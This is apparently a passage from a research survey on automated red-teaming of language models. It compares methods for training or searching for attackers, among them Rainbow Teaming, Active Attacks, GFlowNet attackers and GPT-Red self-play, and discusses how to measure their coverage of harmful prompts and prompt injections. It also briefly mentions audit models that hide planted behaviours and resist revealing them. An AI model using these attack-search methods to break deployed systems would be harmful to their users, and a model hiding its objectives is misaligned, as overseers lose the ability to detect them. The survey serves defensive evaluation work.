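Using goals and repeated attempts preserved much more variety than plain reinforcement learning, though success fell modestly. But the attacks mostly didn't match the goals. Half of the success reward came from the moderation classifier, which rewards any kind of harmful response, and the attackers learned to score well on that half but often scored poorly on the other. The list of 654 goals is therefore a poor guide to what these attacks covered.

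This problem didn't arise in a second task, prompt injection, where no general classifier exists and success was judged only by the question attached to each goal. The trained attackers achieved their assigned goals 32% to 42% of the time, and their diversity of 0.20 to 0.21 was close to the untrained model's 0.23. An attacker can therefore follow a list of goals when it has no easier way to earn reward. Even then, its attacks are distributed according to the weights of the list rather than those of p*.

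*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* also uses an explicit list of goals and reports success separately for each, which shows where the attacker fails. For some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained attackers had a success rate of zero. The language model that turned these goals into instructions had changed their meaning, so the attackers were aiming at something the detectors didn't check for. The researchers also tried adding a diversity reward. In some runs it made the successful attacks more varied and raised success on the held-out goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

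### An archive with one slot per category

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for harmful prompts without training an attacker. It keeps an archive of prompts in a grid of 10 risk categories by 10 attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, the method picks a prompt at random and chooses a different cell to target, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the chosen prompt to fit the target cell's category and style. A judge then compares the tested model's response to the new prompt with its response to the cell's current prompt, and the method keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response.

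The archive discourages repetition more directly than a novelty bonus does, because improving a cell that already holds a strong prompt gains little and copying that prompt gains nothing. The method also doesn't rely on chance to produce rare kinds of prompts. If region C of the example were a cell, the instructions for generating a prompt would name C, even though the base model writes only one such prompt in 10,000. A finished archive would hold one prompt from each of the four harmful regions, so each region would make up 25% of the archive.

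After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archives worked against two Llama chat models, and 98% worked against two other models, according to GPT-4. The method did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Prompts that work in one category are evidently good starting points for others.

But a full grid shows only that at least one prompt works in each cell, and other prompts in the same cell may exploit different weaknesses. The labels can also be wrong, because Samvelyan and colleagues assign each new prompt to the cell they asked for without checking the match with a classifier. A second evaluation, with Llama Guard, partly addresses this by counting a response as harmful only if it violates the cell's risk category, but it doesn't check the attack style. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a later variant, Ruby Teaming, whose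 archive also stores earlier versions of its prompts, which could preserve some of the variety within a cell. No variant of this kind can fill a cell that the designers left out of the grid.

### Active Attacks

Retraining the tested model lowers the reward for old prompts without requiring a list of categories or a measure of similarity. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare an attacker and a retrained tested model to the generator and discriminator of an adversarial network. The feedback is similar, but a discriminator learns from samples of p* and scores all prompts equally once p_g = p*. Refusal training has no such equilibrium. If it continues until the tested model refuses everything the attacker can write, all the harm scores are close to zero and no longer guide the attacker.

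Yun and colleagues built *Active Attacks* around this kind of retraining. They train the attacker with the GFlowNet loss for 1,000 steps against a fixed tested model, and save the prompts that score above a threshold. Then they show the tested model each saved prompt with an instruction to refuse it, and train the model by maximum likelihood to give the same refusals without the instruction. Next they reset the attacker to its starting parameters, empty its replay buffer and begin another round. After five rounds, they train a final attacker by maximum likelihood on the prompts saved from all the rounds.

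The next table applies the method to the running example. It assumes that the attacker reaches its target, p_0(x)exp(h(x)/0.1)/Z, in every round, and that safety training then reduces the harm score of the most common harmful region to zero without affecting the others.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Harmless or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 19.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | refused | 89.5% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
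| 3 | refused | refused | 21.2% | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| 4 | refused | refused | 44.8% | refused | 55.2% |

C's share rises from 0.5% to 45% as the easier regions disappear. If every round contributes the same number of prompts, C makes up 23% of the pool of successful prompts, compared with 0.6% of p*. The pool therefore includes every region but doesn't match p*. The attacker moves from region to region, much like the generator in Metz and colleagues' experiment, but Active Attacks keeps the prompts from every round.

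The reset matters because an attacker that has spent a whole round on A may write prompts from C far less often than the base model does. The attacker writes at most 128,000 new prompts in one round, and about 13 of them would come from C if it wrote C as often as the base model does. Retraining the tested model doesn't make the attacker more likely to find a kind of prompt that the base model almost never writes.

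Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with the ordinary two-stage GFlowNet method in a cross-attack test like the one for Stable-GFlowNet, using 1,024 prompts from each attacker for the safety training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the tested model, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on the copy trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time on the copy trained on prompts from Active Attacks. Results for the other tested models were similar.

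| Tested model | Active Attacks succeeds | GFlowNet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 0.26% |

Yun and colleagues describe the first result as a 440-fold gain. That ratio means little, because 0.07% is only about two successes across three runs of 1,024 prompts each. Active Attacks' success rates also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Gemma. But Active Attacks did better on all four tested models, which is good evidence that it reaches weaknesses the GFlowNet attacker misses. Prompts from later rounds work on the original model as well as the retrained ones. The final attacker succeeded 77% of the time on the original Qwen model, compared with 91% for the GFlowNet attacker.

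The improvement is cheap. Safety training added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, or 5.76%.

The published examples suggest that the GFlowNet attacker missed whole hazard categories. Its prompts against Qwen differ in wording but all fall into the privacy category, while Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the classifier's 11 categories. The count of six is probably too high, because the example for specialized advice is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which looks like a false positive. With a different harm classifier, Active Attacks increased the average embedding distance only from 0.47 to 0.53.

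### A frozen and an updated tested model

Tava's first study showed that retraining the tested model does not always keep an attacker's attacks varied. The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), adds a comparison with a fixed tested model, which the first study lacked. Its three runs began with the same models and random seed. In the first run, the tested model was updated after every second attacker update. In the second, it stayed frozen. The third repeated the first with half the attacker's learning rate. The table gives diversity retention (the spread of attacks on the same behavior, relative to the untrained attacker) and the share of attacks that broke the original tested model.

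| Tested model | Retention, update 12 | Retention, update 24 | Success, update 12 | Success, update 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Updated, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Retraining the tested model seems to have preserved most of the attacker's variety at update 12, but the advantage over keeping the model frozen had almost vanished by update 24. Retention first fell below 0.75 at update 10 with the frozen model and at update 16 with the retrained one, so retraining delayed the loss of variety by about six updates.

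There was only one run of each kind, so chance could account for part of this delay. The first two runs had identical settings until after the second update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The updated run's attacks were also unusually varied at update 12 compared with the three runs of the first study, which also updated the tested model and had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Still, the frozen run's retention was well below that of all four updated runs. Slower learning doesn't fully explain the difference, because at checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.87 with the updated model and 0.64 with the frozen one. Tava had planned only the first 12 updates and extended the runs after seeing the results, so the later figures are exploratory.

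The first study left open whether narrowing requires changes in the tested model. The frozen run shows that it doesn't, because the attacker narrowed without them. Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which depended only on success. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack that resembled an earlier success was also about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure, whether or not the tested model had just changed. By the end, between 80% and 92% of the training attacks in the first two runs began with the same four words.

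This is consistent with a reward that reinforces whatever already works, but Tava didn't test this explanation by changing the reward. The first study's runs also only weakly support one step in the explanation, that a type of attack unusually common among the successes becomes more common at the next update. The correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01.

### Why the two studies differ

Tava's weaker safety training is the most convincing explanation for why its result differs from that of Active Attacks. Each of Tava's updates to the tested model took about 12 optimization steps and used at most 96 pairs of responses. Yun and colleagues used 200 steps with batches of 1,024. In Tava's last six updates, attacks with the most common opening still succeeded 62% of the time against the updated model, compared with 60% against the frozen one, so the attacker was still being rewarded for repeating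 itself. By contrast, the Qwen model that Yun and colleagues trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts resisted 99.8% of that attacker's attacks.

Tava's updates did fit their training data. In the later rounds, the updated model favored the desired response over the harmful one more strongly than the original model did in every pair Tava checked. But a stronger preference for refusing doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Tava notes that more extensive training might have given a different result.

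Very strong safety training can also hide the original model's weaknesses. If the tested model learns to refuse prompts even in regions the attacker hasn't reached, the attacker gets no reward for exploring those regions. Yun and colleagues found that safety training barely changed their model's scores on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning and wouldn't reveal unnecessary refusals.

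Resetting the attacker probably contributed too. Tava's attacker kept its parameters throughout. Once it used one opening for most of its attacks, it rarely tried others. If the tested model had then refused the common attacks, the attacker would have had few successes to learn from.

The two studies also measure different things. Tava assigns each behavior to the attacker and measures the variety of its current attacks on that behavior. In Active Attacks, the attacker chooses its own subjects, and the final attacker trains on prompts from every round. If Tava's attacker used one opening for 26 behaviors, its attacks would still span many hazard categories despite low retention. If Tava had pooled attacks from the whole run, its measure would have included the early variety.

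Replay is a less likely explanation because Active Attacks empties the replay buffer at every reset, so the buffer can't carry prompts from one round to the next. Yun and colleagues also report that their method improved two ordinary reinforcement learning attackers, so its benefit doesn't depend on the GFlowNet loss. But no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Repeating Tava's runs with stronger safety training, both with and without attacker resets, would separate the two most plausible causes.

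### Many tested models at once

Wallace and colleagues applied the same idea on a far larger scale to train GPT-Red, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They used self-play, in which the attacker and the tested models train against each other. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the tested model learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Some of the more complex strategies emerged only late in training. Later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking every earlier version of the tested model, so the attacker was not just losing old strategies as it found new ones.

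An attacker trained alone against a fixed model did well against that model but worse against others, and its strategies were more likely to collapse. This agrees with Tava's results at update 12. Self-play against a single tested model also often led to collapse, even though that model kept learning. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many models with different strengths, so that no single strategy would work on all of them.

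As a demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks that succeeded on each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which shows that the attacker adapts to the model it is attacking. This doesn't show how many kinds of attack it uses on any one model, since using only one kind on each model, but a different one each time, would produce the same pattern. The method spreads attacks over the weaknesses of the chosen models, but an attack earns no reward if it exploits a weakness that none of them has.

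Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse, even within a single training environment. They judged this by reading the attacks, so they have no figure to compare with Tava's retention or Yun and colleagues' cross-attack rates.

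## Measuring how much has been covered

Papers on red-teaming usually report an attack success rate and one or two diversity scores. These metrics don't estimate coverage, and an attacker can improve on all of them while it stops producing some kinds of harmful prompts.

### Success rates and word overlap

The attack success rate is the share of an attacker's prompts that succeed. It depends on the tested model's safety as well as on the prompts (*Be a Multitude to Itself*, 2025). The rate is also an average over p_g, so repetition doesn't lower it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives the example of an attacker that elicits only profanity, although its classifier can detect other kinds of harm. Such an attacker could have a perfect success rate.

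The rate also depends on the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response to each. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high sampling temperature and without any attack technique, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though with a different judge.

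Self-BLEU, the usual measure of word overlap, compares the word sequences in each prompt with those in the others. A lower score means more varied wording, but an attacker can lower it by paraphrasing a single request. The score also depends on the number of prompts compared, because a larger set offers more chances for a match.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compares prompts ten at a time, which avoids the problem of set size. Of its four sets, the human-written prompts varied most in both wording and embedding distance. But the Multi-Jail dataset came second in embedding distance and last in wording, so the choice of measure can change which of two sets ranks as more varied. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in mathematical reasoning, where two solutions can differ in wording but take the same approach.

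### Embedding distance

Mean embedding distance is harder to raise by paraphrasing, but it can be high even when all the prompts fall into one category. Requests for a neighbor's address, an employee's medical file and a stranger's bank records are all privacy violations, but their embeddings may lie far apart because they concern different subjects. The attackers that Yun and colleagues trained with a GFlowNet or with novelty bonuses showed this pattern. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles or risk categories.

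The mean can also hide repetition. An attacker that writes only two prompts, equally often and with embeddings at right angles, has a mean cosine distance of 0.5. An attacker that writes a thousand different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, gets the same score.

Wang, Liu and Pan (2025) describe this problem in reinforcement learning for control tasks in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*. They replace the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which falls sharply when some distances are small. The geometric mean would be too strict for text unless distances had a minimum value above zero, because a single pair of identical prompts would make it zero.

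### Counting categories

Another approach is to count the kinds of attack that succeed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports how many of six threat categories its attacks reach. *AutoPI* uses a taxonomy of six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A class, technique or sub-technique counts as covered if at least one successful attack uses it. The same procedure labels every attacker's successful attacks from their text alone, so an attacker gets no credit for a technique it aimed at but didn't use.

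Measured coverage depends on how fine the list's categories are. With the same attacks on the same model, PIMiner, one of the attackers in the comparison, covered 100% of the classes, 65% of the techniques and 36% of the sub-techniques.

Technique counts also rise with the number of successes. AutoPI's attacker covered 31 techniques and PIMiner covered 22, but with 98 successes each, they averaged 22.9 and 20.4. The taxonomy might also favor AutoPI, which uses it to write attacks. On a measure of embedding diversity, which doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner did as well as AutoPI over all scenarios with one embedding model and better with another. The counts still add information that success rates don't, since CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's attacker but covered only 21 techniques.

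A category can count as covered even as the attacks within it become less varied. In Tava's first study, the attackers kept producing valid attacks for every test behavior, so a count of behaviors covered would have shown no change, but the spread of attacks on each behavior fell by more than a third.

Some measures also reflect how evenly successes are spread across the categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories. Yun and colleagues' "categorical distance" is effectively the same measure, averaging over pairs of prompts a score of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't. Yun and colleagues take their categories from the classifier that also supplied the reward, so its mistakes can affect both the reward and the measured diversity.

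The next table shows these measures for five attackers in the running example. A region counts toward coverage if the attacker writes prompts from it more than 1/1,000 as often as it should.

| Attacker | Success rate | Regions reached | Gini–Simpson index | Coverage of p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only A | 95% | 1 of 4 | 0 | 59% |
| Copies p* without D | 94% | 3 of 4 | 0.41 | 81% |
| Copies p* without C | 87% | 3 of 4 | 0.57 | 99% |
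| Matches p* | 87% | 4 of 4 | 0.57 | 100% |
| Equal shares of A to D | 84% | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 100% |

The success rate falls as coverage rises. The number of regions covered is the same whether the attacker omits C or D, although D has 33 times the weight of C in the target. The Gini–Simpson index hardly changes when the attacker omits C, and *ASPIRE* acknowledges that the index is insensitive to rare categories. The index is also highest when all regions have equal shares, so an attacker that matched p* exactly would score lower than one that covered every region equally.

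### Why the attacker's own samples are not enough

All of these measures average over p_g, while coverage averages over p*. Collecting more prompts from the attacker describes the attacker more precisely but gives no information about a region it never produces prompts from.

Weighting each prompt by its density ratio can get around this when all prompts in a region have the same weight, as they do here. If an attacker almost never writes prompts from B but otherwise matches p*, nearly every batch has an average weight of 0.78 instead of 1, so a developer who had estimated Z from base-model prompts could conclude that about 22% of the target was missing. This estimate would be less reliable for real prompts, because their weights vary enormously.

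*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared reweighted estimates of rare failures with direct counts. Where the samples covered the target worst, the estimates were usually far too low, but a single rare failure in the samples could make them far too high.

### The collision test

Arora and Zhang (2017) estimate how many different outputs a generator has by looking for duplicates among its samples (*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*). They rely on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, 500 samples form 124,750 pairs. If a generator chooses among N equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so about one duplicate pair in 500 samples suggests that N is about 125,000. Arora and Zhang's rule of thumb, the square of the sample size, gives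 250,000.

They tested adversarial networks that generate images. An automatic measure picked out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checked them for duplicates. For two networks trained on photographs of faces, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that each network could produce no more than about 160,000 different faces. The training set contained more than 200,000 photographs. For another network, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, duplicates appeared that often in batches of 500 for airplanes but only 50 for cars. These estimates are upper limits, because a better similarity measure could only find more duplicates.

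Real outputs are not equally likely. For any distribution of outputs, the expected number of duplicate pairs is the number of pairs times Σ p_g(x)². This sum is one minus the Gini–Simpson index, with each distinct output as its own category. If a single prompt makes up 10% of an attacker's output, a sample of 20 will probably contain a duplicate, even if the other 90% never repeats. The test therefore detects collapse well, but an attacker with 125,000 equally likely prompts, all from region A, would get a good result and still miss 41% of p*.

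### Good–Turing estimation

Good–Turing estimation uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next sample will be of a new kind. Suppose we sort 1,000 successful attacks into kinds, and 30 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is then 30/1,000, or 3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general bound on the error of this estimate. At 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples, and reducing it to one point takes about 260,000 samples. The typical error is much smaller than the bound. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds that have appeared fewer times than some minimum, which is useful if a developer needs several examples of each.

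Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they decide to stop. The researchers tried it on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, and needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 10%.

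The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If every failure counts as a new kind and 5% of sessions fail, the probability that the next session reveals a new kind stays at 5% however long testing continues. A small probability also doesn't mean the undiscovered failures are mild, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for a rare failure that does great damage.

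When the samples come from a trained attacker, Good–Turing estimation approximates the probability that the attacker's next prompt will be of a kind it hasn't yet produced. An attacker that writes only 50 kinds of prompt, all from A, will soon have repeated each of them, and the estimate will be zero. This is correct for p_g, but it doesn't measure coverage of B, C and D.

Li and colleagues allow testers to sample from a distribution other than the target if they know the density ratio and it never exceeds some limit. Testers can ensure a limit of 10 by drawing one input in ten from the target. A red-teaming developer could do something similar by mixing base-model prompts into the attacker's. The test would then measure how often a base-model prompt produces a new kind of harm. In the example, this rate must be below 0.16% to show that less than a tenth of p* remains unseen. Even if none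 of the base-model prompts produced a new kind of harm, the developer would need about 1,850 of them for 95% confidence.

### Recall on an independent set

The most direct way to measure coverage is to collect harmful prompts without using the attacker and count how many it can match. If the attacker matches 130 of 200, its recall is 65%. The standard error is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35/200, or 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 72%.

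This estimates coverage of p* only if the 200 prompts are a random sample from p*. The developer can produce such a sample by drawing prompts from the base model and keeping those that succeed. In the example, this takes about 12,400 prompts, far fewer than training an attacker requires, though the number rises as the tested model gets safer. People have to check the kept prompts because many could be false alarms.

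A set of 200 prompts is too small to test rare regions. On average it contains 1.1 prompts from C, and about a third of such sets contain none. A developer who cares about C would have to sample C separately and report recall for it alone.

Deciding what counts as a match is also difficult. A limit on the density ratio, as in *The Coverage Principle*, needs no measure of similarity, but it depends heavily on exact wording. If the attacker gives each of a prompt's 20 tokens half the probability that the target does, the ratio is about a million, even if the attacker often writes the same request in other words.

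A looser rule might count a prompt as matched if its embedding is close to that of a successful attack, or if a judge decides that the two prompts exploit the same weakness. A loose enough rule will match almost anything, so the developer should also apply it to unrelated prompts. If it matches 60% of those, a recall of 65% is little evidence of coverage.

Developers often measure recall on prompts or weaknesses that people have already found, rather than on a random sample. The recall then applies only to that collection, and it can be too high if the collection leaves out what is hard to find. For example, *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find security flaws in mobile apps. At least one agent found 19 of the 24 flaws on its reference list, or 79%. With so few flaws, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 91%. The benchmark's creators had found 23 of the 24 flaws themselves,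 so the list is probably missing flaws that both they and the agents tend to overlook.

### Capture–recapture

If no independent set exists, a developer can compare the findings of two attackers. Suppose one finds 40 clusters of successful prompts, the other finds 30, and 20 clusters appear in both. The second attacker found half of the first one's clusters. If it also found half of all clusters, the total is 30/0.5, or 60. Together the attackers found 50, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, and *Context Engineering* (2026) describes its use for software defects found by two reviewers.

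The estimate assumes that each attacker's chance of finding a cluster doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If both find the same easy clusters, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. This is likely when the attackers start from the same base model and train on the same classifier. There could be another 100 clusters that neither attacker ever reaches, and the estimate would still be 60. If the attackers specialize in different areas instead, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

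The counts in *AutoPI* allow a rough check of capture–recapture. AutoPI's attacker covered 31 techniques and the three other attackers together covered 28, with 25 in common. This gives an estimated total of 31 × 28/25, or 34.7, and the taxonomy contains 34 techniques. This is an easy case because the attackers had already found all 34 between them, and finding weaknesses in an open-ended space of prompts is much harder.

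### Cross-attack tests

Cross-attack tests, such as the one between Active Attacks and the ordinary GFlowNet, compare attackers without sorting their prompts into clusters. If a second attacker succeeds against a model trained to refuse the first attacker's prompts, this is good evidence that the first attacker missed some harmful prompts, or at least that training on its prompts gives incomplete protection.

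Failure by the second attacker is harder to interpret, because refusal training may protect regions that the first attacker never reached, and neither attacker's prompts can reveal a weakness that both miss. The comparison is therefore more informative when the attackers differ in base model, training method and source of reward.

### Planted weaknesses

Researchers can also deliberately add weaknesses to a copy of the tested model by training it to comply with certain kinds of requests that it would normally refuse. They then count how many of these weaknesses the attacker finds. Unlike comparisons between attackers, this test can reveal a region that every available attacker misses.

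*AuditBench* (2026) uses a similar design to compare tools for auditing models. Its models have various hidden behaviors, and many resist revealing them when asked. *AuditBench* also cites an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered a planted objective.

Planting weaknesses of different rarity would help measure coverage. An attacker that writes 110,592 prompts in the same proportions as the base model has only about a 10% chance of writing even one prompt of a kind that makes up one in a million of the base model's prompts. Finding several weaknesses that rare would therefore show that training had improved the search. However, planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the result depends on where the researchers plant them.

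### A second harm classifier

All of these tests depend on knowing which prompts succeed, so the developer should check the results with a harm classifier that wasn't used in training, as *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* does for its held-out goals. Yun and colleagues instead repeated the training with rewards from a different classifier. Their experiment shows that the method works with more than one classifier, but it doesn't test whether the original attacker's successes were real.

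The second classifier should score the apparent failures as well as the successes. People can then read the cases on which the two classifiers disagree, which finds missed harm much more efficiently than reading failures at random. Comparisons between attackers can mislead because a judge may make different errors on different kinds of response. Chouldechova and colleagues show how two systems with a true success rate of 50% can appear to have rates of 46% and 60%.

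### What a coverage claim should include

A reader can judge a claim of coverage only if the developer reports:

- the target distribution, including the base model, its instructions and any harm threshold;
- the rule for matching prompts, and how often it matches unrelated ones;
- the source and size of the independent set, and who checked that its prompts work;
- results from several training runs with different random seeds;
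- the number of prompts written and responses sampled, and the untrained model's result with the same budget.

The interval of 58% to 72% accounts only for the choice of the 200 test prompts, not for differences between training runs, which can be large. At the first scheduled check in Tava's first study, the spread of attacks was 8% above its starting value in one run, and 16% and 21% below it in the other two. One run had earlier reached 66% above the starting value. A conclusion about diversity from a single run would have depended on which run it was and when it was checked, so developers should also choose the stopping point in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

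*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) states that its test cases have "wider coverage", based partly on a plot of embeddings. The plot compares successful prompts from three randomly chosen risk categories with those from another attack method and a benchmark. It can show that one set is more spread out than another, but not what share of any target space the attacks cover.

A checkable claim would be narrower. For example, a developer might draw 200 verified harmful prompts from the base model and report that attackers from five training runs each matched between 60% and 68% of them by writing 100,000 prompts, while the untrained model matched 45% with the same number.
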